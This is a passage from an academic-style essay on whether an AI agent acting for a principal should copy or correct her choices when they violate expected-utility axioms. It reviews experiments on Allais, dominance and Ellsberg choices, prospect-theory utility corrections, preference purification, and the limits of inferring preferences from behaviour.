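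Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data rule by rule and corrected for some people and rules contributing many more conflicts than others. They found that irrelevant alternatives and transitivity were the only rules people revised towards significantly more than towards their opposites. They then ran a new experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people and confirmed the original results for that rule, though the effects were smaller.

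Bayle and colleagues infer that people don't treat violations of the other four rules as mistakes, or at least that the data give no evidence that they do. The weaker claim is safer because there were only seven conflicts with the opposite of consistency and 16 with the opposite of dominance, so even a large difference could have gone undetected. For independence, the lack of a difference is more informative because the online experiment had hundreds of conflicts of each kind.

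Random errors can also look like corrections. Suppose a principal prefers the safer option in both questions of the 3,000/4,000 pair but accidentally picks the other one 20% of the time. She will violate independence with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. If she answers both questions afresh, with no explanation of any axiom, she will satisfy independence 68% of the time. Among people like her, about two thirds of the violators would appear to have learned something. But 32% of those who satisfied independence at first would violate it the second time, so experimenters can detect the problem by letting everyone answer again. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people with conflicts. In the laboratory, however, the original choices stood unless someone changed them, which makes accidental revisions less likely.

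### Violations that people keep on purpose

In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) redesigned the experiment to give people a fairer chance to reject the rules. They dropped the opposite rules, which might have made the sensible ones look better by comparison, and called each rule a "choice assistant". Their 237 participants in Bonn reviewed all their choices about a rule together, whether or not they had broken it. The lotteries also made it easy to see a reason for breaking the rules, which was to avoid the regret of missing a prize that the other option would have paid.

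The team counted a violation as intentional if, by the end, the person rejected the rule and still broke it, and as a mistake if she endorsed the rule and had changed her choices to fit it. They left out less clear cases, and the last three columns show what share of the rest were intentional.

| Rule | Wanted the rule at first | Broke it at least once | Intentional, all participants | Intentional, only those who wanted the rule at first | Intentional, simpler display |
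|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 83% | 52% | 45.3% | 12.8% | no violations |
| Transitivity | 68% | 28% | 73.2% | 43.4% | 83.3% |
| Consistency | 54% | 40% | 75.0% | 45.0% | 71.4% |
| Branch independence | 40% | 40% | 90.6% | 62.5% | 86.5% |

Branch independence matters most here because it is the rule that the Allais choices break. Nielsen and Rehbeck found that 82% of their participants wanted to follow it, twice the share in Bonn, so even the first step, asking people which rules they endorse, gives results that depend heavily on how the rules are presented. Herweg and colleagues did not test the full independence axiom.

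Overall, about 70% of the clear violations were intentional. The share falls by around 30 percentage points for each rule if the team, like Nielsen and Rehbeck, counts only people who wanted the rule at the start. That explains part of the disagreement between the two studies. In the Bonn study, someone who never wanted the rule, broke it and left her choices unchanged counts as a clear intentional violator, but in the Ohio study she would never have reached the revision stage.

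The Bonn method probably counts too many violations as intentional. Someone who rejected a rule at the start can count as an intentional violator by leaving everything alone, but can count as having made a mistake only if she changes her choices. Herweg and colleagues answer that people changed their minds about the rule in 29% of intentional cases and 3% of mistakes, so more than tiredness is involved. But in about 70% of the intentional cases, people kept their original view of the rule.

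The simpler display, which the team showed to a separate group of 112 people, gives another reason for doubt. It listed only amounts and probabilities, so the two questions that tested consistency were identical. Someone who answered them differently can't have been avoiding regret. Yet the team's criteria classified 71.4% of the clear violations as intentional. Some of these people may have been indifferent or wanted variety, but neither is a principled objection to the rule.

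Herweg and colleagues report that 52% of the people they could classify violated at least one rule on purpose. But they could classify fewer than half of the participants, so these deliberate violators make up about 23% of all participants. Another 11% made only mistakes, and 11% never broke a rule.

### Prospect-theory patterns without risk

Under the 1992 prospect-theory parameters, a person values a 10% chance of $25 at about $3.70, although it pays only $2.50 on average. She might simply like long shots. But if she also values a guaranteed payment of 10% of $25 at $3.70, she has made a mistake, because that payment is exactly $2.50 and involves no risk for her to like or dislike.

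Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, asked people to value lotteries and riskless payments. He described both in the same piecemeal way, so people had to work out what the riskless payments were worth. The familiar distortions appeared in the riskless payments too, often just as strongly. People seemed to overweight small probabilities and to be loss-averse, even though these payments involved no probabilities or possible losses. Those who showed these patterns most strongly in the riskless payments also tended to do so in the lotteries. Oprea concludes that much of the behaviour behind prospect theory comes from difficulty in handling complex options rather than from attitudes to risk.

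The possibility that the violations are mistakes is the most direct challenge to the own-choice standard. An agent that pays $3.70 for a 10% chance of $25 because its principal would do so may be copying an error in her arithmetic rather than following her preferences.

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* that Oprea's participants didn't understand the task. By their count, 75% got at least one comprehension question wrong, and those participants chose dominated options at 5 to 10 times the rate in earlier studies. They attribute the similarity between the risky and riskless valuations to this group, since a person who mistakes a riskless payment for a lottery will value it like one.

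Oprea has replied that his critics didn't address the correlation between the two sets of errors. The correlation is about as strong among people who made no mistakes in training, which is hard to explain if confusion about the instructions caused it. Another critic accepts that people make such errors even when no risk is involved, and says researchers have known this for decades, but rejects the conclusion that prospect theory is wrong about risk.

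The correlation supports a modest version of Oprea's claim. Some people seem to use the same poor shortcuts for lotteries as for riskless payments, so part of what looks like an attitude to risk is probably error. But we can't tell from a correlation between people how large that part is for any one of them. The riskless payment has a correct value, but the lottery's value to the principal depends on how she feels about risk, and a principal who is bad at arithmetic may also like long shots.

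The economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber approach the same problem by asking people how sure they are of their own valuations. They call people's doubt about their valuations cognitive uncertainty. People who report more of it tend to give valuations that respond less to changes in probability, as if they were pulling their answers towards a default somewhere in the middle.

That habit alone can produce the popular answers to the 3,000/4,000 pair. Suppose a principal cares only about the average payout but, because she is unsure what a gamble is worth, moves each probability a fifth of the way towards one half. She treats 80% as 74%, 25% as 30% and 20% as 26%. The 80% chance of 4,000 then seems worth 2,960, so she takes the sure 3,000. In the scaled-down question, the 25% chance of 3,000 seems worth 900 and the 20% chance of 4,000 seems worth 1,040, so she takes the chance of 4,000.

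If somebody explained the calculation to her, she would probably prefer the 80% chance of 4,000 to the sure 3,000. Someone with one of Buchak's risk functions could make the same two choices and have nothing to correct. An agent that sees only the choices can't tell these principals apart, but it could learn something by asking how confident each one is. Their answers could still mislead it, since people can be sure of a mistake or unsure about a matter of taste.

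Complexity also affects choices outside the classic questions. Across about a million decisions in 11,000 choice problems, people chose much more erratically when the options were complex, and their errors could look like risk aversion. An agent that learns a principal's attitude to risk from complex questions may therefore overestimate how cautious she is.

### Dominance, framing and independence

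The case for correcting violations is strongest for dominance, although the revision data alone wouldn't show it. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants left about half of the conflicts between their choices and the dominance rule alone, and dropped the rule in another fifth. Better evidence comes from changing how the options are displayed. In Bonn, half of the participants chose a dominated lottery at least once when the display lined up the two lotteries' payoffs event by event. When it listed each lottery's amounts in order, none of the 112 people did. If people stop making a choice once they can see what it involves, an agent has little reason to copy it.

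Even here, there are arguable cases. One of the Bonn questions had these payoffs:

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries offer a 20% chance of €30. The first also offers a 42% chance of €9, and the second a 38% chance of €9, so the first dominates the second. But someone who takes the first lottery has a 20% chance of getting nothing and knowing that the second would have paid her €30. Choosing the second to avoid that regret costs her 36 cents on average, which she might think is a fair price.

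In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2021) gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices about retirement investments, described in several ways that should lead to the same answer under the expected-utility axioms. They then pointed out inconsistencies and let the students reconsider. On average, the reconsidered choices agreed better with almost all of the axioms. This suggests that people don't want their retirement investments to depend on wording alone, though telling students that their answers clash also puts some pressure on them to make the answers match.

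The exception in the Cornell study involved a counterfactual reference point, a comparison with how things might have been. This closely resembles the seller's trick of crediting an account with 4,000 and then describing the options as losses. An agent can reasonably ignore a change of wording that leaves every amount and probability the same. It has less reason to assume that the principal would regard every comparison with what she might have had as a mistake.

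The two standards disagree most about independence, where the evidence for correcting people is also weakest. About a third of the people who had asked for the rule and then broken it changed their choices to fit it, but online participants were equally willing to change their choices to fit the opposite rule. In the German experiment, Savage's argument persuaded 32 of 60 violators, while Allais's argument persuaded more than a third of the people who read it. Many principals would stand by these violations and some would take them back, so an agent that always corrects them or always copies them will act against some principals' wishes.

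These studies also provide little evidence about which choice people would change. Nielsen and Rehbeck picked their questions to produce as many violations as possible, so their results can't show whether revised choices tend to be riskier or more cautious. Even if an agent knew that its principal wanted to obey independence, it couldn't use these results to guess which of her answers to change.

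## Can the principal's utilities be recovered from choices that break the axioms?

Pointing out a conflict doesn't reliably show which choice the principal would change, and an agent often can't ask. An evaluator could instead estimate the principal's utilities from answers she has already given, correcting for the errors in them. Health economists have long faced this problem, because they need utilities for outcomes such as years of chronic illness and the people who supply them violate the axioms.

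In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) propose keeping expected utility as the guide to what the principal should choose, but using prospect theory to interpret what she says. Under the resulting corrected-utility standard, the evaluator asks the principal about gambles, corrects her answers for probability weighting and loss aversion, and scores the agent by expected utility, using the corrected utilities and the true probabilities.

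### Turning answers into utilities

The evaluator assigns a utility of 0 to receiving nothing and 1 to receiving 4,000. In the certainty-equivalence method, the evaluator fixes a chance of winning 4,000, and the principal names the sure amount that is worth the same to her. In the probability-equivalence method, the evaluator fixes the sure amount, and the principal names the chance of winning 4,000 that is worth the same to her. Both methods give a sure amount x that she values as much as a chance p of winning 4,000, so under expected utility, u(x) = p.

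The two methods should therefore agree, but Hershey and Schoemaker found in 1985 that the probability method gives systematically higher utilities. The discrepancies can be large. *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement Under Risk* (Bleichrodt et al., 2007) cites an experiment in which the utility of a single health state ranged from 0.48 to 0.80.

Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005), in an earlier version of that paper, explain the difference by the starting point from which people judge gains and losses. They expect people to base it on whichever option stays fixed during the question. In the probability method, the sure amount stays fixed, so 4,000 looks like a gain and getting nothing looks like a loss. In the certainty method, the gamble stays fixed, and people seem to start from its worst outcome, so everything looks like a gain.

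With w⁺ and w⁻ for the probability weights on gains and losses, and λ for loss aversion, the certainty method gives

u(x) = w⁺(p).

In the probability method, the principal is indifferent when the weighted gain equals the weighted loss:

w⁺(p)[1 − u(x)] = λw⁻(1 − p)u(x), so u(x) = w⁺(p) / [w⁺(p) + λw⁻(1 − p)].

Suppose the principal demands an 80% chance of 4,000 before giving up a sure amount. With the 1992 parameters, w⁺(0.80) is 0.607, w⁻(0.20) is 0.257 and λ is 2.25. The sure amount's utility is then 0.607 / (0.607 + 2.25 × 0.257) ≈ 0.51, compared with 0.80 if we assume she maximizes expected utility.

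| Chance of 4,000 in her answer | Plain reading | Corrected, certainty method | Corrected, probability method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The last column agrees with the 2001 paper's table of corrections, whose entries for these answers are 0.292, 0.512 and 0.760. *Health Utility Bias* (Doctor, Bleichrodt and Lin, 2010) reprints the table.

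The correction can reverse the verdict on an agent. Suppose the principal who makes the popular choices in the 3,000/4,000 pair demands a 95% chance of 4,000 before giving up a sure 3,000. On the plain reading, u(3,000) is 0.95, so she should take the safer option in both questions. The corrected utility is 0.76, which is less than the 0.80 expected utility of the gamble in the sure-thing question, so she should take the riskier option in both.

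The next table shows each agent's total loss over the two questions. The loss is in percentage points of a chance at 4,000, because these answers give the utility of only one intermediate amount.

| Agent | Loss, plain utility of 0.95 | Loss, corrected utility of 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected-value maximiser | 18.75 | 0 |
| Risk-averse maximiser | 0 | 5 |
| Copier | 3.75 | 4 |

The expected-value maximiser ranks worst under the plain reading and best under the corrected one. The copier makes one mistake under each. Under the plain reading, it is wrong to take the 20% chance of 4,000, and under the corrected reading, it is wrong to take the sure 3,000.

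### Does the correction work?

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker tested their formulas on the answers of 48 people and report that the correction removed the discrepancy between the certainty and probability methods. That is encouraging, because they took the parameters from other people's choices about money and did not tune them to remove the discrepancy.

Doctor and colleagues ran a broader test, combining 16 studies in which 1,318 people had valued health states both by the probability method and on a rating scale. A single rating depends heavily on which other health states people are rating, but the team expected this effect to average out over many studies. Before correction, the ratings were lower than the probability-method values by 0.23 standard deviations of the difference between the two. Correcting for probability weighting alone reduced the gap to 0.09, and the full correction reduced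 it to 0.01, which was indistinguishable from zero.

This is good evidence about averages, but averages are less useful to an agent with one principal. Doctor and colleagues applied the formulas to each study's mean score, which gives a different result from correcting each answer and then averaging. If one person answers 0.50 and another 0.90, correcting their average of 0.70 gives 0.42. Correcting each answer first gives 0.29 and 0.65, which average 0.47. The result also depends on the ratings being right on average, and the team acknowledges that the ratings could have an undiscovered systematic bias.

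A simpler remedy may be to avoid questions with a sure option. In 2005, Bleichrodt and colleagues used five methods to measure the utilities of two health states for 65 economics students. Prospect theory fitted best of the theories they tried, but it improved on expected utility only when one option was certain. An evaluator could therefore ask what chance of 4,000 the principal values as much as a 35% chance of 3,000. If the principal answers 28%, then u(3,000) = 0.28 / 0.35 = 0.80, with no correction needed.

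The scaled-down question is of this type. If expected utility holds between risky options, the principal's preference for a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000 implies that u(3,000) is below 0.80. Her mistake was then taking the sure 3,000. But this conclusion depends on assuming that her preference for certainty is a distortion, which Allais denied. The Murcia students also overweighted small probabilities less than people in most other studies, so the method may fail for other principals.

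Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker recommend their correction only as a second-best option, for cases where an analyst can't work through the biases with the person. That is sensible, and it makes the corrected-utility standard a substitute for the reflective one.

### Whose distortions?

The standard parameters are medians, so roughly half of the people in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiment had a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) below 2.25. If the principal who demands a 95% chance of 4,000 has the usual probability weights but no loss aversion, her corrected utility of 3,000 is 0.88 instead of 0.76, and she should take the safer option in both questions. That recommendation changes once λ rises above about 1.8.

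The correction also depends on the principal's starting point. If the principal compares everything with the top prize instead of with nothing, the formula for the certainty method becomes u(x) = 1 − w⁻(1 − p). An answer of 50% then gives a utility of 0.55 instead of 0.42, so the correction raises the plain figure of 0.50 instead of lowering it. The 2001 data suggest that people usually start from the worst outcome, but an evaluator can't observe which starting point a particular principal used.

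An evaluator could estimate separate parameters for each principal, but this takes time and many more questions, and it helps only if prospect theory is the right model for her. Harrison and Swarthout, in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, conclude that the 1992 version of the theory needs to do "a much better job of explaining the data" before anyone takes it seriously.

Other economists tested one of the theory's central assumptions, that the weight on an outcome depends on how it ranks among the possible outcomes. With standard parameters, a change of rank should have altered the relative weights by 20% to 40%. The measured changes were between −3% and +3%, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. This result matters less for simple gambles on one prize or nothing, which the correction formulas use, than for correcting a principal's choices between investments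 with many possible returns.

### Is there a rational person underneath?

Some critics doubt that there are underlying utilities to estimate, an objection that better estimates would not answer. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise what they call preference purification, the common practice of treating departures from standard theory as mistakes and reconstructing the preferences that people would have acted on had they reasoned correctly. They argue that this practice implicitly models a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts her choices.

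The correction from 0.80 to 0.51 shows why this is a problem. The 0.51 comes from assuming that the principal's answer combines a stable utility with two distortions, then subtracting the distortions. Nobody has seen her act on that utility. Correcting an arithmetic error is different, because there is a right answer that the person would recognise. Even if the principal had unlimited time and never miscalculated, she might still dislike giving up a sure amount, and better reasoning would not necessarily lead her to 0.51 or any other fixed number.

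This objection is serious if the corrected figure is meant to be a discovery about the principal's mind, but less so if it is only a proposal for making her choices coherent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends preference purification along these lines. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. A purified preference can then be one that meets a standard of coherence, even if no hidden reasoner already holds it. But coherence alone doesn't determine which of the principal's choices in the 3,000/4,000 pair should change.

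*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* expresses the underlying conflict as a set of axioms. One is normative context-independence, roughly the claim that what is good for a person doesn't change with irrelevant features of the situation. Another is consumer sovereignty, roughly the claim that her own choices determine what is good for her. Both can hold when she chooses the same way in every context. If a seller's wording changes her choice between the same two lotteries, the evaluator has to give up one of the axioms, and the corrected-utility standard gives up consumer sovereignty.

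### What behaviour can't reveal

The principal's choices alone cannot show which parts of them are errors, however much data we have. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only her policy π, which is what she does in every situation, and tries to find a pair (p, R) with p(R) = π.

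Their first theorem says that for any policy and any reward function whatever, some planner connects them. The proof takes one line, because the planner can simply produce that policy whatever the reward. For the principal who takes the sure 3,000 and then the 20% chance of 4,000, at least four readings fit perfectly:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Money, with a utility of 0.76 for 3,000 | With the distortions that prospect theory describes |
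| To take exactly those two options | She always picks what she wants most |
| To avoid exactly those two options | She always picks what she wants least |
| Nothing in particular | She picks those two options regardless |

The third reading is absurd, but observing more of her choices cannot rule it out. If it were true, the best agent for her would reverse everything she did.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations, as scientists usually do when several fit the data, doesn't solve this problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. Given a reasonable programming language, the last three kinds of reading are about as simple as any explanation can be, because each needs little more than a record of what she does. A realistic account of her biases needs much more detail. Reversing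 the sign of both the reward function and the planner also leaves the complexity almost unchanged, so a preference for simplicity doesn't even distinguish a person's goals from their opposites.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring what someone wants requires normative assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that these can't come from observation alone. People share many of these assumptions, which is why everyone rejects the interpretation that the principal always picks what she wants least. But the shared assumptions don't cover the cases where the two standards disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Slovic and Tversky's experiment on the Allais choices as evidence that people differ about what is rational.

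For gambles without losses, prospect theory's formula and Buchak's can be identical, so an evaluator cannot tell from any number of choices between such gambles whether the principal is misjudging probabilities or has a cautious risk function. An evaluator who removes the weights is assuming that the principal is misjudging probabilities.

Different assumptions can lead to opposite conclusions from the same choices. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour, often assumes that people make random errors. In this model, the chance that someone picks an option is proportional to the exponential of its value, so people usually pick the better option but make more mistakes when the options are close in value.

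Suppose an agent fits this model to a principal who always makes the popular choices, the sure 3,000 in one question and the 20% chance of 4,000 in the other. The expected utilities of the safer and riskier options differ by u(3,000) − 0.80 in the sure-thing question and by a quarter of that in the scaled-down one. The best fit puts u(3,000) above 0.80 and predicts that she takes the sure 3,000 about 85% of the time and the 20% chance of 4,000 about 39% of the time.

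The agent would conclude that she really prefers the safer option in both questions and that her choice of the 20% chance is a slip. It would conclude the same if she repeated both choices a thousand times, because repetition doesn't change which utility fits best. The prospect-theory correction, applied to the principal who demands a 95% chance, treats the other choice as the slip. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that any method that treats mistakes as random gives wrong results when the mistakes are repeated.

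Predicting the principal's choices and understanding them are separate tasks. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) distinguishes forward models, which predict what people will do given their preferences, from inverse models, which infer people's needs and desires from what they do. A language model fitted to the principal's choices may be an excellent forward model and still not show why she buys a long-shot ticket.

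Jon Kleinberg and three co-authors named this difficulty the inversion problem in a 2024 article. They say in its subtitle that algorithms should infer mental states and not just predict behaviour. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), a study of how to infer users' motivations from their interactions, cites the article. Inferring mental states is the right goal for an agent whose principal may be making mistakes, but by Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, the agent can't do it without assuming something about which behaviour counts as a mistake.

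A principal who knows that an agent is learning from her choices may also choose more carefully than usual, or exaggerate her caution to make sure the agent notices it. An inverse model that doesn't account for this exaggeration will overestimate her risk aversion.

### Keeping only what her choices agree on

An evaluator can avoid separating the principal's preferences from her mistakes. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel 2008; journal version 2009) proposes a ranking based directly on choices. Roughly, x ranks above y if the principal never chooses y when x is available. If she sometimes chooses each of them when both are available, the ranking does not order them.

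Under this approach, both of her choices in the 3,000/4,000 pair are correct. She takes the sure 3,000 over the 80% chance of 4,000, and the 20% chance of 4,000 over the 25% chance of 3,000, so the option she takes ranks higher each time. The four lotteries are different objects, and the method doesn't require the two rankings to fit a single utility function. The copier gets a perfect score, and the other two agents each overrule the principal once.

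The ranking doesn't order two options when a seller's wording changes which one the principal chooses. If she takes the sure 3,000 when the wording presents the options as gains, and the 80% chance of 4,000 when it presents them as losses, the evaluator can't mark an agent down for picking either one.

Leaving some pairs of options unranked can also protect the principal from a money pump. Suppose she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A when she sees them in pairs, but picks A when offered all three. She has now chosen A when C was available, so C no longer ranks above A, and the cycle is broken. Bernheim and Rangel show that, under weak assumptions, their ranking never contains a cycle. An agent facing a finite menu can therefore always find an option that no other option ranks above.

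*Behavioral Welfare Economics*, a later paper by Bernheim, describes the main advantage of its approach as avoiding assumptions about people's underlying objectives that may be impossible to verify. This approach offers a way around Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because an evaluator who never tries to infer what the principal wants doesn't need a theory of her mistakes.

The method can't detect a mistake the principal makes every time. If she always turns down an operation because she has the wrong figure for its success rate, the method ranks refusal above the operation. It may also leave too many options unranked to be useful. If a principal's choices vary from day to day, one careless choice would remove a ranking that fifty others supported.

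Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that their ranking doesn't settle every comparison, and say that evaluators can refine it on principled grounds. For example, an evaluator could discard choices that the principal made after misreading the question, or while a display hid that one lottery dominated the other. Excluding these choices may let the ranking cover more decisions. The evaluator needs a reason to think each excluded choice was a mistake, but the reason can be specific and checkable, such as a failed comprehension question. The corrected-utility standard needs the much broader assumption that all probability weighting and loss aversion are errors.

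## What should the agent do when the principal avoids unknown probabilities?

The principal knows the chance of every outcome in the 3,000/4,000 pair, but she seldom does outside experiments. A patient might have to choose between an old drug that helps one person in three and a new one that only a few dozen people have taken. Many people stick with the old drug, even with no particular reason to think the new one is worse. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. It violates the axioms in a different way, and it makes the agent harder to score because the agent may have an estimate of the chances that the principal lacks or doesn't believe.

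### Ellsberg's urn

The standard example comes from Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion that the principal doesn't know. Someone will draw one ball at random, and she chooses one of the first two bets below, then one of the last two.

| Bet | Red ball | Black ball | Yellow ball |
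|---|---|---|---|
| On red | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| On black | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| On red or yellow | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| On black or yellow | 0 | 100 | 100 |

People usually choose to bet on red rather than black, then on black or yellow rather than red or yellow. Both times, they choose the bet whose odds they know.

Let b be the probability of a black ball. The prize is always 100, so an expected-utility maximiser takes the bet that is more likely to win. Choosing red over black requires b to be less than 1/3. Choosing black or yellow over red or yellow requires 2/3 to be more than 1 − b, which means b is more than 1/3, so no single probability fits both choices.

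Leonard Savage's version of expected utility covers cases like this, where nobody supplies the probabilities. He proved that a person who satisfies his axioms acts as if she had assigned a probability to every event and maximised expected utility. The urn choices violate one of those axioms, the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two options pay the same whenever some event occurs, changing that shared payoff must not change the choice between them. The principle plays the same role for events as the independence axiom does for lotteries. Here the event is drawing a yellow ball, in which case the first two bets both pay nothing and the last two both pay 100.

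Ellsberg gives the reasoning behind the principle. If the ball is yellow, both bets in a pair pay the same. If it isn't yellow, each pair is a choice between red and black. So if she would choose red after learning that the ball isn't yellow, she seems to have no reason to prefer black in one pair and red in the other.

Ellsberg also describes a choice between two urns of 100 balls, one with 50 red and 50 black and the other with an unknown mixture. Most of the people he asked preferred the known urn whichever colour they were betting on, although red and black can't both have less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn. He collected these answers informally, but later experiments have generally confirmed the pattern for gains. Some have found that people prefer the unknown odds for losses, so an agent can't assume that a principal who is wary of unfamiliar investments will also avoid unknown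 odds when choosing insurance.

### Choosing by the worst case

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed the best-known rule that fits these choices in 1989. In the form given by Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, the chooser has a set C of probability distributions that she takes seriously, and she values a bet f at its lowest expected utility over that set:

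V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)].

She then chooses the bet whose minimum expected utility is highest, which is why economists call the rule maxmin expected utility. Suppose she considers every mixture of the 60 balls possible, so the chance of black can range from 0 to 2/3, and her utility is linear in money.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Value if b = 1/3 | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|
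| On red | 1/3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| On black | 0 to 2/3 | 33.3 | 0 |
| On red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| On black or yellow | 2/3 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

The rule picks red over black, and black or yellow over red or yellow, as most people do. It can make both choices because the principal imagines a different urn for each bet. She imagines an urn with no black balls when she judges the bet on black, and one with 60 black balls when she judges the bet on red or yellow.

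A less pessimistic person can also make the usual choices. Leonid Hurwicz, another economist, suggested giving weight w to the worst case and 1 − w to the best. With the full range of mixtures, the bet on black is worth 66.7(1 − w), and any w above one half leads to both of the usual choices.

### A violation that costs nothing

To score an agent by expected utility, the evaluator needs a probability for black. If the evaluator makes the obvious choice and treats black and yellow as equally likely, then b = 1/3 and the two bets in each pair have the same expected utility. An agent could therefore violate the sure-thing principle every time and still get a perfect score.

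With any other value of b, the usual choices contain exactly one mistake, and the expected loss is 100 times the difference between b and 1/3. If b is 0.40, the mistake is betting on red, and the loss is 6.7. If b is 0.25, the mistake is betting on black or yellow, and the loss is 8.3. As in the 3,000/4,000 pair, one of the choices is wrong under the theory, but the evaluator has to supply the number that determines which.

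Under the even prior, the principal has an expected loss only when she accepts a smaller prize to avoid the unknown odds. If she takes a prize of 95 on red over a prize of 100 on black, she chooses a bet worth 31.67 over one worth 33.33 and loses about 1.67 on average. Sixty such choices would have an expected cost of 100. A strict worst-case chooser who thinks there may be no black balls would accept a prize of just 1 on red, giving up 33. If she were sure of at least 29 black balls, she would choose the 100 on black over the 95 on red.

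She may not need to pay at all. If she can also bet on yellow for a prize of 100, she can toss a coin and bet on black for heads and yellow for tails. Her chance of winning is

½b + ½(2/3 − b) = 1/3,

whatever is in the urn. That gives her the same odds as red, with the full prize. Ellsberg remarks in a footnote that coin tosses of this kind might affect people's choices in his two-urn example. The difficulty is that once the coin has landed on heads, she holds the bet on black and may want to swap it for the 95 on red. An agent that tosses the coin and keeps to the result would spare her both the swap and the fee.

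### Is it rational to avoid ambiguity?

In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), which drew several replies, Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that avoiding unknown probabilities is not rational. Their test is whether the principal would be embarrassed by her choices once she understood what they lead to. They find the choices in Ellsberg's urn experiments harmless on their own, but absurd when she receives information partway through.

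Suppose she has paid a small fee to hold the bet on black or yellow when she could have had red or yellow for free. She then learns that the ball isn't yellow, and she may switch from black to red. After she updates each probability in her set, the chance of red is (1/3)/(1/3 + b), which lies between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black lies between 0 and 2/3. Red has the better worst case, so she switches. She now holds the bet on red or yellow, which she could have had without the fee.

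If she anticipates this, she will prefer not to learn whether the ball is yellow. With these numbers, she would pay up to 33.3, the difference between the worst-case values of the two bets, to avoid finding out. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare her to a statistician who chooses not to look at the data.

She could also stick to her original plan, but then money she has already spent affects what she does. Suppose she can pay 30 beforehand to raise the payoff on yellow from 0 to 100. If the ball turns out not to be yellow, her plan is to bet on black if she paid and on red if she didn't. By then, the two situations differ only in the 30 she can't get back.

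Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people avoid unknown odds because they have learned that somebody else often controls them. If a bookmaker fills the urn after hearing that the principal will bet on black, he'll leave out the black balls. Her suspicion is sensible there, but it is a mistake to carry it over to an experiment that nobody has rigged.

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that the principal isn't averse to information. She turns it down because it would make her abandon a plan she likes, much as a smoker might throw away his cigarettes to keep himself from smoking. If she could commit herself to the plan, information would never hurt her and would sometimes help. He accepts the critics' test but argues that she passes it if she has thought her preferences over and still holds them, even if the critics would be embarrassed to hold them.

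One of his examples shows the value of commitment. Without information, she must choose between a bet that pays on red or yellow and one that pays only on black, and the better worst case is 33.3. If she will first learn whether the ball is yellow, she can plan to collect on yellow and otherwise bet on black, which has a worst case of 66.7. But without commitment, she would switch to red on learning that the ball isn't yellow, and would gain nothing from the information. As in the two-round game, an agent under instructions she can't change could carry out the plan, so Al-Najjar and Weinstein's examples count for less when an agent does the choosing.

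Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with the critics that nobody has shown the usual choices to be a rational response to ambiguity, but he thinks the principal should keep all the reasonable probabilities rather than settle on one. Her beliefs should rank one option above another only when it does better under all of them, and should leave the two unranked when different probabilities favor different options.

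Replacing an unknown probability with an arbitrary number can do harm, as Nehring shows with a version of Pascal's wager in which many jealous gods each reward only their own followers. A believer gets 9 if his god exists, −11 if a rival does and −1 if there are no gods. An unbeliever gets −10 if any god exists and 0 if none does. Following a particular god is better than not believing if that god has more than a 5% chance of existing. But with 25 gods and no evidence to separate them, someone who picks one at random can expect −10.2 if some god exists and −1 if none does, which is worse than the unbeliever gets in either case. An agent that settles on a convenient estimate just so it can choose could make the same mistake.

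### Having no grounds for a probability

In *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that the standard theory doesn't explain what makes a belief reasonable. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler make this their main complaint in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (2009). They ask for the probability that all cydophines are abordites, two words the reader has never seen. Answering 72% breaks no axiom, but nobody could defend it. Even 50% stops looking neutral when one asks the same question about semi-cydophines and super-abordites.

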